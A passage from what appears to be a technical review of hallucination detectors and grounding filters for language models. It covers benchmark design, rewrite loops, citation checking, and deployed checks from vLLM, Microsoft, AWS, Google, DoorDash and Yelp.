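| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or retrieval methods | 2 | 5 |

The rewriter, GPT-5.4, fixed 64 per cent of the errors, but when told to fix correct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted, it turned 20 per cent of them into errors. Masimov and colleagues use the term *phantom refutations* for correct claims that the checker refuted and the system rewrote. Of the 76 claims that the checker still refuted in the final answers, 27 were phantom refutations and 49 were errors.

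A single run caught 36 to 41 per cent of the 59 errors, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 per cent. The 59 include only errors that the checker flagged at least once, so its true recall could be lower. But each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so GPT-5.4 may not have made every error in every run. Checking one answer three times might therefore help less than these figures suggest.

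The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, about a sixfold reduction. Masimov and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction because they compare the 284 wrong claims with the number of final answers that contained a genuine error, which was 32 of 1,920, or 1.7 per cent.

The 1.7 per cent also leaves out errors that the checker accepted. To estimate these, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and put the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 6.7. Each answer had about seven accepted claims, so if the errors were independent, about a fifth of answers would contain at least one, with a range of 5 to 40 per cent across the interval. The mistakes were small but could matter clinically. One was a heart-rate threshold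 of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

### When a loop finds nothing left to fix

In the cardiology study, 85 to 95 per cent of the loops ended with no refuted claim, depending on the retrieval method. A loop could end this way because the rewriter had fixed the error or made the claim too vague to refute, or because the checker had missed the error on a later pass.

Missed errors alone could produce a rate that high. Suppose a checker refutes a wrong claim 40 per cent of the time, independently on each pass, and the rewriter only rephrases the claim. After the first refutation, the checker sees up to three new versions. It refutes all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, so about 94 per cent of the loops end with no refuted claim, even though the rewriter has fixed nothing. The real rewriter fixed many errors, but the rate at which loops end can't show that it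 did.

Rewriting can also make a text worse with each round. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, analyse loops in which the system rewrites every text, whatever the checker's verdict. If each round fixes a share r of the wrong texts and damages a share d of the correct ones, accuracy approaches r/(r + d). With the rates used earlier, r = 0.6 and d = 0.2, accuracy would settle at 75 per cent even if 90 per cent of the generator's original texts were correct. Rewriting only the texts the checker flags raises this limit to 95.5 per cent, because most of the correct texts are then left unchanged.

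Wu and colleagues tested such loops on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Under favourable conditions, five compulsory rewrites raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 74.0 to 87.5 per cent. With deliberately unsuitable prompts, they lowered it from 70.0 to 11.6 per cent. In that second test, a rewrite made a correct solution wrong on 55 per cent of problems, and in 24 per cent of such rewrites a majority of the checker's votes favoured the wrong version.

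*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) found a smaller decline when a model had to revise computer code. When the model received detailed reports of its program's behaviour, 82.0 per cent of its repairs were correct after one revision and 67.3 per cent after two. When it received only a pass-or-fail result, the rate stayed at 70 per cent.

One safeguard is to keep the current version unless a rewrite is clearly better. Wu and colleagues asked the checker for eight votes on each version and accepted a rewrite only if it received at least five more votes than the current version. In a test with Llama-3-8B, where the checker could hardly tell right from wrong (t − f was 0.03), five compulsory rewrites cut accuracy from 80.3 to 5.7 per cent, but with the safeguard it was 79.3 per cent. The safeguard also limited improvement under the favourable conditions, where the Qwen model reached 87.5 per cent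 after five rewrites without it and 81.0 per cent with it.

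## Tests of the classifiers themselves

A detector's score depends as much on the design of the test as on the detector. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a detector on several benchmarks. Its F1 was 99.6 per cent on HaluEval, where a language model had been asked to write the wrong answers, but 66 to 69 per cent on benchmarks of errors that models had made without being asked to.

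### Planted errors and human labels

To test a classifier, researchers need texts whose errors are already known. They can plant the errors, usually by asking a language model to write a wrong answer, or they can collect ordinary outputs and have people mark the errors.

Planting errors takes little effort and lets the tester control what kinds appear, but it sometimes fails. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, asked a model for nine kinds of wrong answer to questions about company filings. A second check confirmed that the answer was wrong in 66 per cent of attempts for the hardest kind and in all attempts for the easiest. Without that check, a detector would be penalised for accepting correct answers.

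Answers with planted errors can also differ in length from correct ones, which lets a classifier detect them without checking the facts. The filings come from PHANTOM, a benchmark with 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers. The wrong answers average 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0. About three quarters of the wrong answers have at least 55 words, but only about a quarter of the right ones do. A rule that flags every answer of 55 words or more would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent without using the filing.

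Natural errors avoid this problem, but people overlook many of them. The best-known collection, RAGTruth, contains 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied documents or data. Annotators marked passages that contradicted the source or lacked support in it. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project in which pairs of annotators rechecked 408 of the responses, raising the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 responses themselves and found 1.68 times as many cases of error as the original labels recorded.

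A good checker scores worse than it should when the test labels miss some errors. If the labels mark only 100 of every 168 wrong answers, a perfect checker will flag all 168, but only about 60 per cent of its flags will be counted as correct.

### The PARALLAX comparison

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study compares 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contains both a right and a wrong answer, so a method that examines the model's activations may detect differences in wording between the two answers rather than the model's uncertainty.

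To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu added a baseline that only compares the words of an answer with those of the reference answer. The table compares its AUROC with those of three detection methods. SAPLMA and DRIFT are probes trained on labelled examples. SAPLMA uses the activations of one layer, and DRIFT uses the differences between four layers. SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions among ten repeated answers.

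| Collection | Word similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (both answers in prompt) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (both answers in prompt) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Legal cases (both answers in prompt) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (both answers in prompt) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth (model answers freely) | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
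| HaluBench (model answers freely) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The baseline's score of 0.98 on HaluEval does not prove that the other methods rely on wording, because the baseline has access to the correct answer and a filter would not. A rerun in which the model wrote its own responses to the HaluEval questions gives more direct evidence, since DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

Most of the established methods that need no labelled errors did little better than guessing on every collection, although several reached 0.67 on HaluBench. The two probes were the most consistent exceptions. They beat the word-similarity baseline on TruthfulQA and HaluBench, and both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench across twelve models, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report results on all twelve models only for these three methods and a variant of DRIFT. They ran the full set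 of 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. An automated judge also supplied the labels for HaluBench, so a high score there partly measures agreement with another model.

The RAGTruth result needs more caution. The narrow range of scores given earlier comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's summary, but their full results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They also call that range the limit of detection on such data, but their probes had too few labelled examples to support so strong a claim. Singh and colleagues trained on 10,563 responses from the same benchmark and got AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84.

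### Errors that a model repeats

SelfCheckGPT may do badly partly because checks based on agreement miss errors a model repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by asking four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each trivia question three times. When asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, though he plays football. When asked who composed *The Mission*, it gave three different wrong answers.

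Darshan and colleagues call an error a "ghost" if at least two of the three answers agree and "flickering" if they all differ. When they used disagreement among the answers to tell errors from correct answers, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for flickering errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for ghosts.

Some of the ghost scores are worse than guessing, probably because the study counts a question as an error only if all three answers are wrong. Questions that the model got right only once or twice therefore count as correct, and their answers vary more than three identical mistakes do.

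The AUROC for all errors together is the average of the scores for ghosts (repeated errors) and flickering errors, weighted by how common each kind is. On questions from the collection TriviaQA, the model LLaDA repeated 77 per cent of its errors. The check's AUROCs were 0.51 for LLaDA's ghosts and 0.96 for its flickering errors, which gives 0.61 overall. A second model, Dream, repeated only 30 per cent of its errors, and AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.88 give 0.77 overall. The check is equally useless for both models' ghosts, and its overall score is higher for Dream only because a smaller share of Dream's errors are ghosts.

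Darshan and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly circular, because agreement defines the two groups and is also the signal being tested. They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other signals. When they compared the wording of the full responses, flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 0.13 to 0.29. When they compared meanings, using numerical representations of the text, the difference was 0.08 to 0.26.

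Their strictest test used a single response. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps, so a detector can see when each word of the answer settles and how confident the model was beforehand. Ghosts, the repeated errors, remained harder to detect than flickering errors, though for Dream the difference was statistically significant on only one of three question sets. But the AUROC for ghosts rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so a detector can identify them to some extent.

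Whether a model repeats an error depends on the model as well as the question. Of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream failed, LLaDA repeated the same wrong answer on 248. Dream's answers varied on 181 of those 248. A second model's uncertainty could therefore warn of some of the first model's repeated errors, although it would also cast doubt on answers to questions that are hard only for the second model.

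### Checkers that hold a source

A checker with a source can catch "baseball" however often the model repeats it, if the source gives Noto's sport. Three datasets are commonly used to test such checkers. RAGTruth covers question answering, summaries and descriptions of data. FaithBench also contains human labels of naturally occurring errors from several models, but it has no long documents. The third is LLM-AggreFact, described earlier.

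Singh and colleagues' probes scored 71 to 75 per cent balanced accuracy on RAGTruth. On LLM-AggreFact, which was kept out of training, they scored 67 to 70 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Running the text through a larger open model hardly helped. The best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837 across models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

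RAGTruth could inflate such scores because error rates differ greatly between the models that wrote its answers. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 4.4 per cent of GPT-4's answers in the question-answering part contain an error, compared with 51.2 per cent of Llama-2-7B's. In a test with equal numbers of answers from these two models, a classifier could recognise Llama's style and flag all of its answers without checking them. It would catch 92 per cent of the errors and accept 66 per cent of the correct answers, giving it a balanced accuracy of 79 per cent.

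Singh and colleagues' probes did not rely heavily on recognizing which generator had written a response. When each generator's responses were scored separately, the two best probes still had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85. The probes could still have used a similar shortcut based on the task, though. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that errors are much more common in RAGTruth's descriptions of data than in its other two tasks.

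Accuracy also varies by task. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, tested MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth responses. The AUROC was 0.950 for question answering but 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two tasks. An operator who saw only the question-answering score would greatly overestimate how well the checker works on summaries.

Yu and colleagues' own checker illustrates why source checking is hard even with a capable model. It splits an answer into claims and compares each with short, overlapping sections of the source, then with the whole source. In their example, an answer about a free trial includes the claim that verified new users can extend it once by seven days. The limit to the free trial, the limit to verified new users and the seven days are in three different sentences of the source. No single section contains all three, so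 only the comparison with the whole source finds the support. On the 408 relabelled responses, this checker caught 71.8 per cent of the wrong answers, and 84.5 per cent of its flags were right. Its F1 was 0.776, against 0.424 for the best of the other methods they tried.

### Frontier models as judges

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that prompting a language model to judge the text was competitive with specially trained detectors, contrary to some earlier reports. Stronger judges seem to do better, though there is little evidence on the newest ones. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) compared researchers' labels of whether 648 texts were faithful to their input with the verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the labels, both on the 540 texts used to refine the prompt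 and on the 108 held back, but was too expensive to use for the whole study.

Two judges can agree with experts about equally often and still differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had models grade legal research against a list of requirements and compared their grades with those of experts. It measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.726 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.715. But Gemini failed work the experts had passed more than three times as often as it passed work they had failed, while for GPT-5.4 the ratio was 1.3. A Claude judge was about as strict as Gemini. A filter built on one of the stricter judges would probably reject more good text too, although checking a text against a source is a different task from grading it against requirements.

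False rejections can also result from how a classifier defines an error. RAGAS, a widely used automatic measure, scores the share of an answer's claims that the supplied text supports. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied it to 20 answers to questions that the supplied text only partly covered. RAGAS marked down all 20, including the five that the study's author had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, along with advice and simple arithmetic on figures from the text. A judge that followed the study's instructions agreed with the author on 19 of the 20. A filter that used RAGAS with a strict threshold would therefore reject answers for saying that information is missing.

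### Accuracy by type of error

A single score can hide large differences between kinds of error. Chen, Zhu and Wang tested a prompted detector on their planted errors. The table shows seven of the nine kinds.

| Kind of error requested | Attempts that produced an error | Errors the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Number | 88.1% | 6.8% |
| Date or period | 97.1% | 11.1% |
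| Name | 78.8% | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 100% | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 88.1% | 38.2% |
| General, as in the original PHANTOM data | 66.3% | 46.8% |

The detector missed 19 to 24 per cent of errors, whatever the length of the filing. Contrary to what one might expect, for most kinds of error it did worse when the wrong answer differed more from the right one. It was good at detecting one altered figure in an otherwise correct answer but poor at detecting an answer that departed from the filing throughout. A test made only of swapped names and numbers would therefore overstate how well this detector works.

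The detector's overall accuracy of 80.2 per cent means little because about 89 per cent of the test answers were wrong, so a checker that flagged every answer would have scored higher. An improved version reached 95.6 per cent, but its prompt included the correct answer, which a filter would not have.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found an even wider range. They studied figures that Mistral-7B, a small model, invented when summarising financial texts, especially after they fine-tuned it on financial writing. Their rule-based detector searches for patterns such as a currency symbol next to a number, then checks the source. Two annotators labelled outputs for 50 texts, and the table compares the detector's results with the labels they agreed on. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published counts.

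| Invented claim | Errors missed | Sound outputs flagged | Balanced accuracy | Annotators' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency ("USD 1.3 billion") | 1.1% | 13.0% | 93% | 0.88 |
| Amount without a currency ("3.3 billion") | 46.6% | 3.8% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Claim with no amount ("stable debt levels") | 45.7% | 12.0% | 71% | 0.45 |

The errors in the second row are invented amounts, not real amounts that are wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand. The 46.6 per cent figure also overstates how many bad summaries would go unnoticed. Thirty-two of the 34 missed errors came from source texts that contained no amounts. On such texts, the fine-tuned models invented an amount with a currency in at least 90 per cent of their summaries, so the first rule probably flagged many of the same outputs.

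In the first row, the rules wrongly flagged seven sound outputs, six of them because they repeated a correct figure from the source in a form the rules failed to match, such as "$X million".

The last column limits what readers can conclude from the others. The annotators agreed well about amounts with a currency but much less about claims without figures, and Li and Liu left out the outputs the annotators disagreed on. The detector's error rates in the third row therefore come from the clearer cases.

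### Invented citations

References are a good way to test a checker that has no source document to compare against, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) contains 2,526 references in the format that computer scientists use for bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 are valid. Most of the others are valid references that a program altered, but some come from language models, and 108 are invented citations found in real papers. Kim and colleagues sort the errors into 14 categories by the work a person would have to do to find them.

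| Work needed | Categories of error |
|---|---|
| One look-up at most | Invented identifier, non-existent venue, placeholder authors, date in the future |
| Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title, wrong venue, another paper's authors, preprint presented as published, real identifier with the wrong details, merged references, incomplete author list |
| Close checking | Title that is a word or two off, wholly invented but plausible paper, preprint with the wrong venue and year |

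The models had to judge each reference from memory, except where noted in the table below. An identifier here is a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper.

| Checker | False references caught | Valid references flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 88% |
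| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 60% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-5.1 flags eight times as many valid references. This difference determines whether a conference that checks thousands of papers can use the tool, because someone has to look into each flag before accusing an author. Kim and colleagues consider 2 per cent a realistic rate of false references. At that rate, only about 16 per cent of Gemini's flags would be right, the highest share among the models.

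Most models caught nearly all the errors that a person could check with one look-up. They did worst on references that listed another paper's authors or a slightly altered title, errors that take exact knowledge of the real paper to catch.

Searching databases increased both the errors caught and the false alarms. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could choose to use a reference-checking program, it flagged 43.1 per cent of valid references, about 3.4 times as many as without the program in the same round of tests. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, but each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only when several databases lack the paper or when a record contradicts the reference.

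#### Letting the checker abstain

The reference-checking program bibtex-updater can return "uncertain", and its score depends heavily on how the test counts those verdicts. It gave a definite verdict on 86 per cent of the references. When uncertain references were counted as accepted, it caught 82.0 per cent of the false references and flagged 5.1 per cent of the valid ones. Excluding them raised those figures to 99.2 and 5.6 per cent, but somebody still has to check the excluded 14 per cent.

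Abstaining is more useful when another checker takes over. Kim and colleagues passed the uncertain references to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five searches for each. Together, the program and Claude caught 99.0 per cent of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the valid ones. This is probably the best result such a system could achieve, because they developed the program alongside the benchmark's categories and it may do worse on other kinds of error.

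#### Prompts, updates and definitions

In a test on 150 references, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, so the benchmark is more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how many false alarms it will raise.

A company can also change the model behind its interface without notice. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2 per cent of valid references in May 2026 and 15.4 per cent in September.

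An audit of the labels found that 27 references in one part of the benchmark were real but had been marked as false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. Until the labels were corrected, Sonnet's false alarms counted as correct detections.

Conferences have not agreed on what counts as an invented citation. Citing a real paper with the wrong venue is a mistake, but perhaps not a fabrication. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such references as false positives, bibtex-updater alone ranked above the two-stage system.

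### From a test score to a working filter

Test collections usually contain far more errors than real traffic because testers want to study errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built their benchmark, TRIVIA+, from questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer. This selection helped raise the share of wrong responses to 35 per cent without planted errors.

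A smaller share of flags are correct when errors are rarer, as calculated earlier. Selecting the questions this way may also change the acceptance rates, because correct answers from that model enter the collection only if their wording is unusual, and a checker may reject such answers more often.

The models used to generate test responses also become outdated. RAGTruth's responses all come from 2023 models, and most of its errors come from the weaker ones. Singh and colleagues' probes ranked GPT-4's answers just as well as they ranked those of the other five models. This is mildly reassuring, but a 2026 model may make mistakes that none of the six made.

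Classifiers can lose as much accuracy on new subject matter as on text from a new generator. On references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1 to 75.9 per cent. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5 and 88.7 per cent of the valid papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ran later, stayed at 7.3 and 12.0 per cent. These two models may have memorised the papers, in which case their false-alarm rates would also rise on papers newer than their training data.

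Finally, these tests score each text separately, so they do not show how well a checker would choose among drafts, which depends on the few texts it scores highest. RAGTruth has six responses to every prompt, so a tester could let a checker choose one of the six and count how often the annotators had found the chosen response free of errors. This test would still be easier than most reranking, because the six responses come from different models, and drafts from a single model are more likely to share the same mistake.

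## What reports from deployed filters show

Companies that run filters publish a lot about how the filters work and how fast they are, but rarely report how many correct answers the filters reject or how many errors they miss. A partial exception is HaluGate, released in December 2025 by vLLM, an open-source software project for running language models. vLLM reports that HaluGate's main detector misses nearly half of all errors and that a third of its flags are wrong.

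### How HaluGate works

HaluGate checks answers that a language model writes after calling a *tool*, such as a database of landmarks. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns the years 1887 to 1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model writes that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

Three small classifiers run in turn. The first reads the user's request and decides whether the answer needs fact-checking, as it would for a question about a date but not for a request for a poem, an opinion or help with code. The second compares the answer with the tool's result and marks the words that the result does not support, here "1950" and "500 meters". The third is an entailment classifier that explains each mark. It rates a contradiction as severe and an unsupported detail as less severe. If the tool's result supports the words after all, HaluGate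 removes the mark.

The operator can have HaluGate block a flagged answer, insert a warning into its text, or only log the problem. In vLLM's sample configuration, HaluGate instead puts the warning in the response's header, which users do not normally see, so they still get the flagged answer unless the application acts on the warning.

| Request | Added delay | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
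| Not factual, according to the first classifier | about 12 ms | HaluGate releases it without a check |
| Factual, but with no tool result | about 12 ms | HaluGate releases it with a warning that it is unverified |
| Factual, with a tool result | 76 to 162 ms | The other two classifiers check it |

Errors in the first row reach the user without any warning. For example, help with code can include a false statement about what some software does. The first classifier was right on 96.4 per cent of validation examples, but vLLM trained it on collections of trivia questions, stories and code. These are probably easier to tell apart than real requests that mix facts with creative work.

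In the table's range of delays, the 76 ms is the sum of the components' median delays, and the 162 ms is the sum of their 99th percentiles, the delays that only 1 per cent of runs exceed. The second classifier alone takes about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms for 16,000, so the range must come from shorter contexts. vLLM also reports that the first classifier makes the system 72.2 per cent more efficient when about 35 per cent of requests are not factual. Skipping 35 per cent of equally long requests would save at most 35 per cent of the work, so the higher figure must depend on some other assumption.

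The second classifier has an F1 of 59 per cent. The third can remove false flags but cannot add missing ones, so even if it were perfect, nearly half the errors would remain unmarked. vLLM gives no error rates for the three classifiers combined and does not identify the texts or labels used to calculate the F1.

### Grounding checks from cloud companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell similar checks to companies that build their own applications. The customer sends a text and a source, and the service checks whether the source supports the text, so all three test faithfulness to the source rather than truth. The table draws on Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*. The length limits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, come from Microsoft's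 2024 documentation.

| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest source | 55,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 200 passages of 10,000 characters |
| Longest text to check | 7,500 characters | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |
| Languages | English | English, French and Spanish by default, more in the Standard version | No limit stated |
| Result | Supported or not, with optional explanations | Scores for support and relevance | Support score and citations |
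| Text that fails | Customer decides, or the service rewrites it | Service blocks or only reports it | Customer decides |

Amazon's relevance score catches answers that are faithful but don't address the question, such as a correct statement about London in reply to a question about Japan's capital. The customer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. AWS explains that if an answer scores below either threshold, the user sees a message the customer wrote in advance.

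The default version, called Classic, lowers the support score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard version tolerates these, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for conversational uses. The same answer can get different scores in the two versions, so a customer who switches has to test the thresholds again. A customer can also switch by accident, because the service returns to Classic if a settings update leaves out the version. The filter's error rates then change even though the thresholds stay the same.

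Google's support score roughly equals the share of an answer's sentences that the source supports. In one of Google's examples, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic*, then says in a second sentence that the film "starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". That sentence is half right but counts as unsupported, and the answer scores 0.54. Like the averaged scores in the news-summary experiment, this score can stay high when a long answer contains a single error. An answer with one false sentence among 20 would score about 0.95, the same as Google gives a two-sentence answer with no errors. Google also offers a score for each sentence. The service skips sentences it classifies as containing no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found."

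Microsoft built its detector as an entailment classifier because a language model had missed too many unsupported claims when asked whether a text was supported. The detector gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. A slower mode adds explanations, but in 2024 Microsoft required customers to supply their own GPT-4o to use it.

A check can stop working without anyone noticing. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that Microsoft's groundedness detection service correctly flagged a text of 750 characters but not one of 751. It returned an error message only above 7,500 characters. This is one user's experience with a preview version, and Microsoft may have fixed the fault since. But in the customer's records, an unchecked text of 751 characters would have looked the same as a correct one. Testing the service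 with texts of various lengths that contained known errors would have revealed the problem.

#### Microsoft's automatic correction

Microsoft's service can also rewrite unsupported text to match the source. Microsoft announced this feature in September 2024, in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, and still labelled it a preview in May 2026. In one example, the service changes a patient's name in a summary from Kevin to Jane, the name in the source.

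In another example, a user asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5 per cent. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This correction drops the date, and would replace a true answer with a false one if the rate had risen to 5 per cent since July 2024. Microsoft acknowledged at launch that the feature aligns text with its sources but does not guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

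#### Amazon's 75 per cent

None of the three companies gives error rates in its documentation. When Amazon launched its check in July 2024, it claimed the check could remove up to 75 per cent of hallucinations from document summaries and answers based on documents, according to Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024). This figure is a maximum that Amazon measured itself, and it means little without the number of correct answers blocked, because a filter that blocked three quarters of all answers at random would also remove 75 per cent of hallucinations.

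### Delay and price

vLLM estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents per request. Google states that its check takes less than half a second. For Microsoft's, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* counts each 1,000 characters as one record, and Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide from a company that sells cost-management software, puts the price at $0.38 per 1,000 records. Checking 7,500 characters therefore costs about 0.3 cents. If the source counts too, a check at the maximum length costs about 2.4 cents, which is no cheaper than vLLM's estimate for a GPT-4 judge.

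A filter may make users wait much longer than its check takes to run. Chatbots usually display words as the model writes them, but a filter that judges the whole answer can block it only if the application holds back the text until the end. vLLM calls HaluGate's delay negligible because a model typically takes 5 to 30 seconds to write an answer. However, a user who would otherwise have started reading at once has to wait those 5 to 30 seconds as well. The application can instead display the text and check it afterwards, but AWS warns that its service may then mark an answer as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

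### Customer support

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, runs a chatbot that helps thousands of couriers a day with problems such as a delayed order. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its filter. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated checker, but it was too slow and expensive to run on every answer. The filter it adopted starts with a cheap test that compares the answer with passages from DoorDash's help articles. An answer that closely resembles a passage goes to the courier. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the articles support the answer and whether it fits the conversation and complies with company policy. If the answer fails, the system can try again or pass the courier to a human agent.

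An answer can copy a help article almost word for word and still get a number wrong or leave out a "not". Such an answer may well pass the similarity test and never reach the language model. The entailment classifiers that Falke and colleagues tested made a similar mistake with news summaries.

Jia and colleagues report that the filter reduced hallucinations by 90 per cent and severe compliance problems by 99 per cent. If every rejected answer went to a human agent, a 90 per cent reduction would mean a false-acceptance rate of 10 per cent, far below the 33 per cent for the commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested. But Jia and colleagues do not describe how they counted the errors or how common the errors were before filtering. If they used an automated judge, the result would leave out any errors it missed.

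They also do not report how many correct answers the filter rejected or how many couriers it sent to agents. With human agents as a fallback, a false rejection makes the courier wait longer and adds to the wage bill, but the courier still gets help. A strict filter is therefore easier to justify here than in a system that only withholds the answer.

Yelp, the local business review site, uses narrower rules in its support chatbot. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) explains that the language model often invented web links, so a program now checks that each link in an answer comes from a help article the system retrieved. Invented links are easy to detect with certainty, unlike most factual errors, but a real link can still lead to an unhelpful page. For requests about cancellations and reviews, where mistakes carry high legal or financial risk, the chatbot sends a fixed reply instead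 of generating one.

Yelp found in a controlled comparison that its new chatbot resolved twice as many requests as the old one. The old one relied on menus and fixed phrases, so the result reflects the whole redesign, not just the filter. Yelp does not report how many answers its checks rejected or how many wrong ones they let through.

### Clinical notes

The most detailed evidence on filtering clinical notes comes from a test on old records, not from a system in use. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to summarise 100 patients' hospital stays. Their checker splits each summary into statements. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's records and uses the same Llama model to judge whether those facts support the statement. Chung and colleagues also tested the checker on summaries the patients' own doctors had written.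 Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements as supported, not supported or not addressed by the records.

On the machine-written summaries, the checker agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on 92.7 per cent of full sentences and 88.8 per cent of shorter, single-fact claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7 per cent of sentences and 88.5 per cent of claims. Chung and colleagues conclude that the checker outperforms the average clinician, but the comparison favours the checker, because a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than one other person. The published figures imply that a typical clinician agreed with the majority on roughly 92 per cent of sentences and 94 per cent of claims. These estimates slightly favour the clinicians, since each one's vote counted towards the majority. By this measure, the checker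 was about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on claims.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well clinicians agree on errors, because the records supported most of the machine-written statements. When at least one clinician labelled a statement in these summaries "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31 to 34 per cent of the time. The labels are therefore least reliable for unsupported statements, which are the ones a filter is meant to catch.

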